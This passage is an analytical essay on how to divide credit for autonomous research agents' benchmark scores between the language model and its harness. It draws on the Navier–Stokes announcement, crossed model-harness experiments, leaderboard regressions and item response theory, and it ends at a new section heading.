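# Model or harness? Attributing the successes and failures of autonomous research agents

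## What a research agent consists of, and what its score measures

An autonomous research agent proposes ideas, runs experiments and revises its work over hours with little or no human help. It consists of a language model and a harness, also called a scaffold. The model takes in and produces text, and the harness is the software that runs the experiments, returns the results to the model, keeps a record of earlier attempts and ends the session. Leaderboards usually show an agent's benchmark score beside the model's name, although the score depends on both the model and the harness. Nobody has settled how much each contributes, and *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, lists this question among the field's most consequential open measurement problems.

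### The Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

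OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes agents that ran on an internal model, still in training, that was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The agents could read a cached copy of the internet and run code. They worked in groups whose members could message each other. Staff gave the groups different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. Staff also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one in about 50 hours by showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no outside force.

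In response to that success, OpenAI's researchers moved agents off the other Millennium problems, added the Euler result to their prompts, and switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost of the effort at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

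OpenAI says it released the result to report on the progress of its models. The model may well deserve most of the credit, but readers can't check this from the announcement, which includes no run in which the same model worked alone and none in which GPT-6 Astra worked in the same groups with the same shared notes. Some of the credit also belongs to neither the model nor the harness. People chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result, and Quanta Magazine reported that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

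Other recent results in mathematics needed a much simpler harness. In August 2026 Astra solved ten open problems, including a question in algebra, whether nonsofic groups exist. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models, Sol and Fable, have since proved that they exist, using their ordinary chat interfaces. A chat interface is a minimal harness, so the model seems to deserve most of the credit for solving that problem. A single successful run can't show whether Navier–Stokes was the same sort of problem.

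### One cycle of the agent

Most research agents are much smaller than OpenAI's, and one agent is enough to show what the model does and what the harness does. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks. Each task gives the agent an instruction, a sandbox with a working but mediocre program, a script for testing its attempts, and a time budget of 2 to 12 hours. For example, the task might be to improve how a small language model is trained.

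The harness first builds the context, which is all the text the model will see at this step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reports that Codex's context includes general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the sandbox permissions, the working directory and the user's request. From the second step on, it also includes the session history. Some of the instructions are specific to one model, so even this part of the harness is tailored to the model.

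*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the consequence. Let *s* be the agent's full state, meaning everything in its context and stored memory, and let *c* be the function the harness uses to turn that state into a prompt. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on *s* only through *c(s)*. If the harness drops a failed experiment from the prompt, even a very capable model may repeat that experiment.

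Next, the model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. The model makes the scientific choices at this step. For example, it might hypothesize that the learning rate is too high and write a command to test this. However, it can only request tools on the list supplied by the harness.

The harness then runs the command, though the model partly controls this step too. The shell tool in Codex has an optional field for a time limit, so the model can decide how long a training run may last, but only because the harness's designers included the field.

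When the command finishes, the harness filters the output and adds it to the context, which grows with every cycle. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. In an early version of this feature, a user triggered the replacement and the model wrote the summary. Codex now starts the replacement automatically, so software controls when earlier material is removed, though a model has had at least some influence on what is lost.

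Some harnesses now include a critic, a program or additional model call that judges the work and can send it back for revision. The harness determines when the critic runs and whether its verdict is binding. If the critic is a model call, the quality of its verdict depends on the model used, which may be the same one that did the work.

Finally, something has to decide whether the agent continues. In Codex, the loop ends when the model writes a message instead of calling a tool. AutoLab adds a deadline. Xu and colleagues found that some models quit after very little exploration, while others used up their time without leaving a valid solution. All the models in the main comparison ran in the same harness, which supports attributing this difference to the models. But adding one line to the prompt, telling the model to keep improving its solution until time runs out, might change when it stops.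 It would then be hard to tell whether the score reflects the model's own persistence or the prompt's instruction.

Published definitions disagree on whether the prompt belongs to the model or the harness. Chen and colleagues group the prompting strategy with the model and count only the surrounding software as harness. Zhang and colleagues count prompt construction as part of the harness. Their boundary is more useful to an evaluator, who can rewrite a prompt but cannot retrain the model. However, they also call every step from context construction to stopping a harness decision, which is too broad, because a model that ends its own run or summarises its own history is making those decisions itself.

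### From one run to a score

At the end of the session a separate program grades what the agent has left behind. For tasks about speed, AutoLab compares the running time *m* of the agent's program with the time *m*_B of the original program and the time *m*_R of a solution written by a human expert:

score = ½ × log(*m*_B / *m*) / log(*m*_B / *m*_R), cut off at 0 and 1.

If the original takes 100 seconds and the expert's version takes 10, an agent that reaches 10 seconds scores 0.5 and one that reaches 1 second scores 1. The score depends only on the finished program, so it would be the same whether the model produced the right idea immediately or the harness made it try forty ideas and keep the best.

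Zhang and colleagues write the score as B(M, H), the result of model M in harness H. This is best read as an average over many runs, because a model samples its words at random and two runs of the same setup can get different scores. A single run's score is B(M, H) plus or minus this rerun noise.

Xu and colleagues ran every model three times on every task and reported three figures. Avg@3 is the mean of the three scores, and best@3 is the highest. Dominance is the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins on avg@3, with a tie counting as half a win. Avg@3 estimates B(M, H), and if the runs are independent, its noise is that of a single run divided by √3. Best@3 is higher than B(M, H) on average, and the gap grows with the noise, so best@3 favours an erratic agent over a steady one with the same mean. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ,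 the gap averages about 0.85σ.

The choice between avg@3 and best@3 can change a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Kimi K2.6 by 0.50 to 0.46 on avg@3 but trails it by 0.59 to 0.60 on best@3. GPT-5.4 scores 0.36 on avg@3 and 0.53 on best@3. An agent can reach its best@3 score in practice only if something can recognise the best of its three attempts. A harness that always did so would make best@3 the agent's ordinary score, at three times the cost, without any change to the model.

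### Dividing the credit

AutoLab's main results hold the harness fixed, so they give B(M, H) for many models and a single H. To see what the harness contributes, the harness has to vary as well. The smallest experiment that does this crosses two models with two harnesses. The numbers here are invented:

| | Minimal harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 50 |
| Strong model | 55 | 60 |

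A team that starts with the weak model in the minimal harness and ends with the strong model in the full one gains 40 points. That gain can be correctly divided between the model and the harness in two ways, depending on which is upgraded first. If the team upgrades the model first, the score rises from 20 to 55 and then to 60, so the model accounts for 35 points and the harness for 5. If it upgrades the harness first, the score rises from 20 to 50 and then to 60, so the harness accounts for 30 points and the model for 10.

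The two accounts differ because the effect of the model depends on the harness. The strong model adds 35 points in the minimal harness and 10 in the full one. The difference, 10 − 35 = −25, is the interaction. If the two effects were additive, the strong model in the full harness would have scored 20 + 35 + 30 = 85. A negative interaction suggests that the upgrades provide some of the same benefits. Perhaps the full harness prompts the weak model to test its code, which the strong model does anyway. A positive interaction would mean that each upgrade increases the other's effect.

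Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found interactions between model and harness in results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in more than one harness. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, moving from a general-purpose harness to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific reasoning, the specialised harness made all the models more accurate and cheaper to run. The interaction therefore has to be measured separately for each benchmark.

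One way to get a single answer from the table is to average over both orders of upgrading. The model's share is then (35 + 10) / 2 = 22.5 points and the harness's is (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5. These are also the two main effects, since a main effect is the average change from swapping one factor, taken over all settings of the other. In game theory the same average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the members of a coalition. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites (2026)* uses the method to explain errors in forecasts of credit losses, mainly because the answer no longer depends on an arbitrary order. The shares also add up to the whole gain, and a component that never changes the result has a share of zero. *Who's the MVP? (2025)* applies the method inside an agent, dividing the credit among modules for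 planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The calculation needs a score for every combination of parts, so the number of scores doubles with each added part, from four for two parts to 16 for four and 1,024 for ten.

Even after averaging over orders, the split between model and harness depends on the starting point. Suppose the minimal harness had no tools, so that neither model could run an experiment and both scored 0, while the scores with the full harness stayed at 50 and 60. The total gain is now 60, of which the model's share is (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 points and the harness's is (60 + 50) / 2 = 55. The harness's share has risen from 44% to 92% only because the baseline changed. Gundlach and colleagues give the same warning about their own findings, noting that many of the harnesses they studied would have looked far better against a baseline without tool calls. The split also depends on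 which models are compared. If two models are nearly equal in strength, their scores differ little, and the harness's share rises.

So "the harness's share" is undefined until someone specifies which models and harnesses are being compared, and either the order of the changes or that the result is averaged over orders. Many practical decisions depend instead on the gain from a single change. A laboratory that already has the full harness needs to know that buying access to the strong model adds 10 points, while one that already has the strong model can expect 5 from building the full harness. The Navier–Stokes announcement gives only one cell of such a table, from a run in which the model changed partway through, so it cannot be used to calculate any of these differences.

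Researchers who compare models and harnesses hold three views. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the model does when the models are of comparable strength. The opposing view is that the model determines the score, and that an elaborate harness mostly supplies what a better model will soon do unaided. The third view is that a benchmark score measures only the particular pair of model and harness that produced it, and cannot be assigned to either one alone.

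## First view: the harness decides the score

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues set out the fullest argument that the harness decides the score, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. They don't apply it to short tasks, where the harness has few chances to intervene, or to comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the rest.

The formal version compares two variances (average squared distances from the mean) of B(M, H), the score of model M in harness H. HV(M) is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, and MV(H) is the variance of different models' scores in one harness. The thesis is that HV is often comparable to MV or larger. If two models differ by 3 percentage points on a leaderboard and changing the harness can move either score by 10, the ranking is weak evidence about which model is better unless both ran in the same harness.

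### The argument from control theory

Zhang and colleagues use control theory to describe the model as an open loop and the harness as the controller that closes it. An open loop runs without feedback, like a heater on a timer. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and adjusting the heating. The model sees only the context that the harness builds, so it can recall an earlier step or learn that a command failed only if the harness includes that information.

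They conclude that three properties of a reliable long run belong to the harness. The first is stability. A run is stable if the expected distance between the agent's state and the states consistent with its goal is no greater after each step than before it. The second is context drift, the statistical divergence between the current context and the initial one. The third is control lag, the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem, such as a failed tool call, and a correction reaching the model. They argue that a better model may make fewer mistakes, but that the response to a mistake depends on the harness.

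*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that fits this account. An agent running Qwen 3.7-Plus was using Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, when a dialog box stopped responding. The model identified the problem, but that observation got lost in a growing history, and the agent returned to the same dialog for more than 400 steps. The paper's own harness keeps a separate record of failures and unfinished work, and gives each subtask a fresh context. In that harness, the same model moved on to the evidence it still lacked, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

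The harness clearly mattered there, but Zhang and colleagues' own equations suggest that stability, drift and lag are not properties of the harness alone. The agent's next state depends on its action, which the model chooses, so a model that makes useful edits can be stable in a harness where a weaker one is not. Drift also depends on the model, because the context fills up with the model's commands and their output. Drift isn't always bad, since an agent that has learned a lot will have a context very different from the one it started with. Control lag depends least on the model, but even here a capable model may notice a wrong result that no detector flagged.

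The argument also supports less than the thesis claims. It shows that an agent needs some harness to supply feedback, but a very simple one can do that. Whether the harnesses in use differ by more than the models do is an empirical question.

### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues tested the thesis by running every model in every harness. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, the agent must change the code so that the project's tests pass. Each model-harness pair attempted every task twice, with at most 50 steps per task.

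The minimal harness kept every earlier step in the context, described every tool at length, returned raw error messages and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness capped the context at about 32,000 tokens, summarised older steps and retrieved the five most relevant ones. It also offered only the tools that suited the task and retried after timeouts, rate limits and network faults. The full harness added a self-check at every step, detection of repeated actions, fuller validation of outputs and rollback to an earlier checkpoint.

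The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs, with row and column means added:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the other two models. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. The average HV was 18.48 and the average MV was 2.37, a ratio of 7.80. The three models together used fewer tokens in the full harness (about 82 million) than in the minimal one (109 million), so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. The logs suggest that the full harness helped by catching many failed edits and useless test commands before the agent submitted its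 work. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of what they had learned or broke tests that had previously passed.

The ratio of 7.80 is not a ratio of the harness's contribution to the model's, however, because both averages include the interaction. To see this, write each score as the grand mean plus a model effect *m*, a harness effect *h* and a remainder *x*, which holds the interaction and any rerun noise. Along one model's row, *m* is constant, so the scores vary through *h* + *x*. Down one harness's column they vary through *m* + *x*. The cross terms cancel on averaging, which leaves:

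average HV = variance of *h* + variance of *x* = 16.7 + 1.8 = 18.5

average MV = variance of *m* + variance of *x* = 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4

Separating the three parts makes the result more favourable to the harness. The harness's main effect accounts for about 88% of the variance in the table, the model's for 3%, and interaction plus noise for the remaining 9%.

The same ratio can hide a large interaction between model and harness. Ma and colleagues reproduce official results for two models in four harnesses on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks that mix graphical programs with the command line. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks in Claude Code, 35.1% in OpenClaw, 28.1% in Hermes Agent and 13.2% in Codex. GPT-5.5 passed 14.9%, 33.3%, 31.6% and 35.1% in the same harnesses, in that order. The variance is 13.0 for the harness, 0.1 for the model and 74.1 for interaction plus noise. The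 ratio of average HV to average MV is only 1.17, although the two models have almost the same mean. Each model's score depended heavily on the harness, but the harness that was best for one model was worst for the other.

Zhang and colleagues also count how often two models swap places when the harness changes. They find six reversals in nine comparisons, which they offer as proof that interactions are too large to ignore. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra task solved in one of the two runs, so the count overstates the evidence for reversals. Rerun noise looks small in this experiment, since no pair's two runs differed by more than one point. Agreement this close is about what one would expect if only one or two of the 100 tasks could go either way.

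### How the choice of models and harnesses shaped the result

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were close, between 44.6 and 45.4. This fits the thesis, which concerns comparable models, but it also guarantees a small model variance. A fourth model scoring about 9 points below the average of the other three in every harness would have made the model and harness variances equal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent test of whether models are comparable, since the leaderboard scores also depend on harnesses.

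Zhang and colleagues placed no matching restriction on the harnesses. The minimal one lacked even retries, so a network fault could make it fail a task where the others would have recovered. Excluding the minimal harness lowers the ratio from 7.80 to about 3.3, which still favours the harness. Comparing only harnesses that developers choose from might give a much lower figure. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three production harnesses and found that swapping them changed about as many task outcomes as a rerun did. Zhang and colleagues concede that HV depends on which harnesses an experimenter samples, and that nobody has standardised the choice.

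Even the full harness may have been far from the best available. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, lists a developer-reported score of 80.2% for Kimi K2.6 on all of SWE-bench Verified, almost 20 points above the model's best result in the experiment. The experiment's limits of 50 steps and 4,096 output tokens per model call may explain part of that gap.

The tasks are also poorly suited to testing a thesis about long work, since human annotators judged that 91 of the 100 would take a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on some of its material. A model that has memorized a fix needs less help from any harness, so contamination could have reduced both the harness effect and the differences between models.

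Zhang and colleagues designed the harnesses to differ in stability, drift and lag, but they did not measure these properties in the experiment, and several features changed at each step. The scores therefore support the claim that these harnesses mattered more than these models, but they do not show that the control-theory account explains why.

### Evidence from public leaderboards

Public results cover many more models and harnesses, though nobody assigned models to harnesses at random. Gundlach and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They put accuracy *p* on a logit scale, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so that a gain near 100% counts for more than an equal gain in the middle. They predicted this transformed accuracy from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which explained about half of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the harness to this regression improved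 the fit more than adding the model did. The regression had to account for the benchmark first because most harnesses ran on only one benchmark, and an easy benchmark would otherwise have made its harness look good.

Because the regression controls for cost, it measures performance at a given price. Stronger models usually cost more, so the regression may attribute some of their advantage to cost. The harness can also greatly affect cost. In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness matched the general-purpose one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues liken this to two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year.

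Most of these comparisons share one baseline, the leaderboard's generalist harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Some models seem to perform very badly in it. Zhang and colleagues cite the leaderboard for a gap of almost 48 points between o4-mini's scores in SWE-Agent, a specialised coding harness, and in the generalist harness. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the page with those results, lists one version of o4-mini at 50% in SWE-Agent and 2% in the generalist harness. A score of 2% looks more like a failure to work with the harness at all than an ordinary difference in quality.

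Zhang and colleagues say that such gaps are much larger than the spread between models in either harness. The leaderboard contradicts this, since models in SWE-Agent alone range from 24% to 72%, also a 48-point gap. The leaderboard has only 50 tasks and one run for most model-harness pairs, so noise can be considerable. One pair using Claude Opus 4.1 ran twice and scored 54% and 68%.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 submissions to the full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, of which only 61 named a single usable model. Among models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in nine harnesses, had the largest gap, at 29.8 points. For the five model-harness pairs submitted more than once, scores differed by a median of 5.4 points between submissions of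 the same pair.

The comparison of 15.6 with 5.4 suggests that harness differences are well above noise, but both figures are probably too high. Teams often improve a harness between submissions, so the 5.4 points probably include real changes as well as noise. For example, three submissions that paired a harness called epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. A range also tends to grow with the number of scores in it, which inflates the figures for models that appeared in many harnesses. If scores are normally distributed, the expected range of nine is about 2.6 times that of two.

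In the same data, the model matters about as much as the harness. When the harness stayed the same and the model changed, the median range was 12.0 points. Liu and colleagues also fitted separate model and harness effects to the 20 pairs that overlapped enough to compare. The estimated effects spanned 37.6 points for harnesses and 47.9 for models, but the fit is fragile because it has 16 free parameters and only 20 scores. They conclude that the two effects are of the same order, and warn that teams choose the model and harness together, so a skilled team can make its harness look better than it is.

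### Vendors' figures and newer experiments

Several of the gains that Zhang and colleagues cite come from companies describing their own products. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, reports that changes to the harness alone moved LangChain's coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Zhang and colleagues give the gain as 13.7 points. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* reports that an internal database agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when the company simplified the harness, replacing most of its specialised tools with one that runs shell commands. Companies have little reason to publicise harness changes that achieved nothing, so these cases show how much a harness can matter, but not how much it usually does.

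On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standardised harness, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code added 9.5 points. Morph's page shows that by September 2026 the range among the top six on that leaderboard had widened, from 45.9% to 61.5%. But the top three had run in a different harness from the others, so the wider range can't be credited to better models alone.

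Independent figures are more useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, reported in a December 2025 newsletter that switching harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It called the harness the biggest influence on performance, but it was comparing the harness with other details of the test set-up, such as the prompt and the computing environment, not with the choice of model.

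*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is a more controlled test, with preregistered hypotheses and five models run in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It reports gaps of up to 28 points between harnesses for the same model, and the harness effects varied significantly from model to model. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software agents, also found substantial but uneven effects. It attributes the gains less to extra components or tokens than to better regulation of how agents explore and act.

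For long tasks, the experiments by Ma and colleagues may be the best support for this view. Their harness has a manager that picks the next subtask, an executor that carries it out and an auditor that can inspect the result but not change it. All three roles used the same model, and the executor ran inside Claude Code, which was also the baseline. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, the pass rate on WeaveBench rose from 51.8% to 80.7%. Their harness used 2.3 times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra tokens. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens.

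Ma and colleagues also ran two models in both harnesses on 17 game-related tasks from WeaveBench. Qwen 3.7-Plus averaged 0.524 in Claude Code and 0.733 in the new harness, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.680 and 0.809. Upgrading both the model and the harness therefore raised the score by 0.285. Averaged over the two possible orders of upgrading, the harness contributes 0.169 of that gain and the model 0.116. The weaker model in the new harness also beat the stronger model in Claude Code, as the first view would predict, though 17 tasks are too few to establish how much each contributes.

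### Replies to the objections

Zhang and colleagues expect critics to say that better models will make elaborate harnesses unnecessary. They reply that Claude Code's developers have redesigned its components as models improved, rather than removing them. They also cite an automated method that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% by improving its harness. The GAIA experiment offers some support, because the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured harnesses on the harder questions. But the stronger model gained less in Ma and colleagues' game tasks, so the evidence is mixed. The continued use of harness components also doesn't show that they still contribute more than the model.

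If the harness distorts comparisons, another solution is to test every model in the same one. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid way to compare models, but point out that the resulting ranking holds only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others. A standard harness can also become outdated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026, when the organisation upgraded its harness, computing environments and token limits together.

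A more basic objection is that users always get a model and a harness together, so dividing the credit is artificial. Zhang and colleagues agree for products, but they criticize leaderboards that present the combined score as a ranking of models. They propose that developers publish a description of the harness, called a Harness Card, with every score.

Zhang and colleagues say their thesis would be refuted if a crossed experiment on long tasks with comparable models found that average MV exceeded average HV. They also say it would be in tension with work such as *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which estimates separate abilities for models and harnesses, if those abilities varied systematically less between harnesses than between models. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) has since found that pattern on SWE-bench Verified, attributing 53% of the variance in ability to the model, 38% to the harness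 and 9% to the particular pair. Its sample is not limited to models of similar strength, so the result doesn't refute the thesis as Zhang and colleagues restrict it, but it does count against extending the thesis to agents in general.

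## Second view: the model decides the score

Early language models learned only to continue text, so a harness had to make them plan, call tools in the right format and check their results. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks with real tools, and the models have picked up much of this behaviour. If so, a simple loop that runs commands and returns the output should be nearly enough. Further engineering would add little, and most of the remaining variation in scores would come from the model.

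Some evaluators already build on this idea. SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is the command line, so that readers can compare models like for like. Epoch AI uses a prompt similar to the one in those runs.

### Estimating the abilities of models and harnesses

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Okan Bulut, who studies educational measurement at the University of Alberta, makes the most detailed statistical case for this view. Bulut uses item response theory, a method developed for exams that estimates every candidate's ability and every question's difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. A candidate whose ability matches a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance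 to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%.

Bulut treats each leaderboard run as a candidate and each coding task as a question, and divides the candidate's ability into three terms:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* + *μ* + *γ* + *δ* − *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent solves the task, *β* is a constant, and *d* is the task's difficulty. The model's effect *μ* and the harness's effect *γ* stay the same whatever they are paired with. The pair term *δ* is the effect of a particular pairing that *μ* and *γ* don't explain. Bulut assumes that each kind of term follows a normal distribution and estimates its variance. The model's share is the variance of *μ* divided by the combined variance of *μ*, *γ* and *δ*.

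The main data are 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. The estimated variances are 1.66 for the model, 1.19 for the harness and 0.29 for the model-harness pair, which gives the 53/38/9 percent split mentioned earlier. Bulut excluded two further runs because their files wrongly marked most or all tasks as unsolved. Including them would have raised the pair's variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

Bulut doesn't trust the 53/38/9 split, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model. If a model and a harness appear together once and nowhere else, that run provides almost no evidence about the true split. Suppose their combined ability is 2 units above average. Nothing in the data shows how to divide those 2 units, so the method uses the estimated variances and assigns 53% to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the pair.

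To find the informative runs, Bulut repeatedly removed any run whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness had only one model. That left 35 runs, with 10 models and 10 harnesses. In these runs, the model's share is 81% (interval 54% to 93%), the harness's is 14% (2% to 39%) and the pair's is 5% (2% to 14%). The intervals are wide because there are so few models and harnesses.

The model's share of the variance rose from 53% on the full leaderboard to 81% in the smaller set, where models and harnesses properly cross, mostly because the models in that set vary more. The model's variance tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11, while the harness's fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the models in the smaller set had varied only as much as those on the full leaderboard, the harness's share would have been 30%, not 14%.

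Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows a better test because 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one harness and most runs attempted each of the 89 tasks five times. Across 143 runs, the model's share of the variance is 88%, the harness's 8% and the pair's 4%. The intervals are much narrower, at 82% to 93% for the model and 4% to 14% for the harness. The harness's variance is small here, at 0.22, but still enough to matter. On a task that an average agent solves half the time, a harness one standard deviation above average raises the chance of success to 62%, compared with 82% for a model one standard deviation above average.

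Bulut also predicted the scores of held-out runs from their model and harness alone. On Terminal-Bench, when both had appeared in other runs, the predictions were off by 4.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 when using the mean score of the same model's other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, for new pairings of models and harnesses that had each appeared in other runs, the mean was slightly more accurate, off by 7.2 points against 7.4. Knowing the harness therefore barely improves the forecast once the model is known. This may be the most useful evidence for the second view, although these estimates, like others from leaderboard data, are not causal effects.

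### Whether the abilities simply add up

*Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues) uses the same formula without the pair term and concludes that model and harness abilities add up without interacting. Bulut rejects strict additivity, based partly on the same Terminal-Bench results, which Ge and colleagues collected.

The two analyses used different tests. Ge and colleagues used AUC-ROC, the probability that their formula gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the two abilities scored 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller scored 0.937. A test that barely separates such different formulas is unlikely to detect a modest interaction. The predictions depend mostly on task difficulty. Bulut found that within a single run, they ranked tasks no better than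 the tasks' average solve rates did.

Bulut instead removed the pair term from the formula, which then fit significantly worse on both benchmarks. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a harness from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of tasks in that harness and 38% to 39% in two others. The pair term also absorbs rerun noise and unrecorded differences between versions of a harness, so a significant pair term doesn't prove that models and harnesses interact. Addition still approximates scores well, but Ge and colleagues warn that this may change as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

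### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) compares models and harnesses more directly. Its benchmark uses tasks that industry experts had already completed in their own work, such as animating a character or reviewing chest X-rays. Each agent works on a virtual machine for up to five hours. With the OpenClaw harness, the share of tasks that earned full credit ranged from 4.3% to 21.1% across models, a gap of 16.8 points. (The discussion mentions 12 models, but the results table lists 14.) Scores varied less across harnesses, by 4.9 points across five harnesses with GPT-5.5 and by 7.2 points across three with Claude Opus 4.7.

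Sun and colleagues conclude that the model is the dominant factor. The standard deviation of scores was 4.8 points across models and 1.9 across harnesses, so scores varied about 2.5 times as much across models. Comparing ranges would exaggerate the difference because there are 14 model scores and only five harness scores, a problem that standard deviations largely avoid.

The same results table includes a less favourable case that the comparison leaves out. Sun and colleagues also ran the older GPT-5.4 in three harnesses, one of which was ALE-Claw, their own simplified version of OpenClaw. The table gives the percentage of tasks with full credit:

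| | OpenClaw | ALE-Claw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.5 | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.1 | 23.0 | 24.0 |

Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added 0.6 points in OpenClaw and 16.8 in Codex. The Codex gain was as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 14 models. Changing the harness shifted GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points but GPT-5.5's by only 2.9. ALE-Claw drops features such as plug-ins and scheduled prompts, and its system prompt is about 65% shorter. GPT-5.5 did slightly better without these features, while GPT-5.4 did much worse. GPT-5.4's Codex result may partly reflect a fault in the set-up, since the model used about an eighth as many tokens there as GPT-5.5 and earned no credit on the hardest tasks.

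Some evidence also comes from scientific work. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested three models in two harnesses, in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. The language models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance in success that the study's statistical model explained, the type and scope of the task for 30.1% and the harness for 1.5%. But the language models differed widely in strength, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both harnesses were plain loops that differed mainly in how the model requested tools. A harness with a critic or a long-term memory might have made more difference.

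A second experiment in the same study offers stronger evidence for this view. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, which is more help than an ordinary harness provides. One or two steps improved results in routine work, such as predicting material properties with machine learning. But in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution, agents improved only when given almost all the steps. At least for these models, the harness could not make up for weak reasoning.

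### Thirty-five releases of one harness

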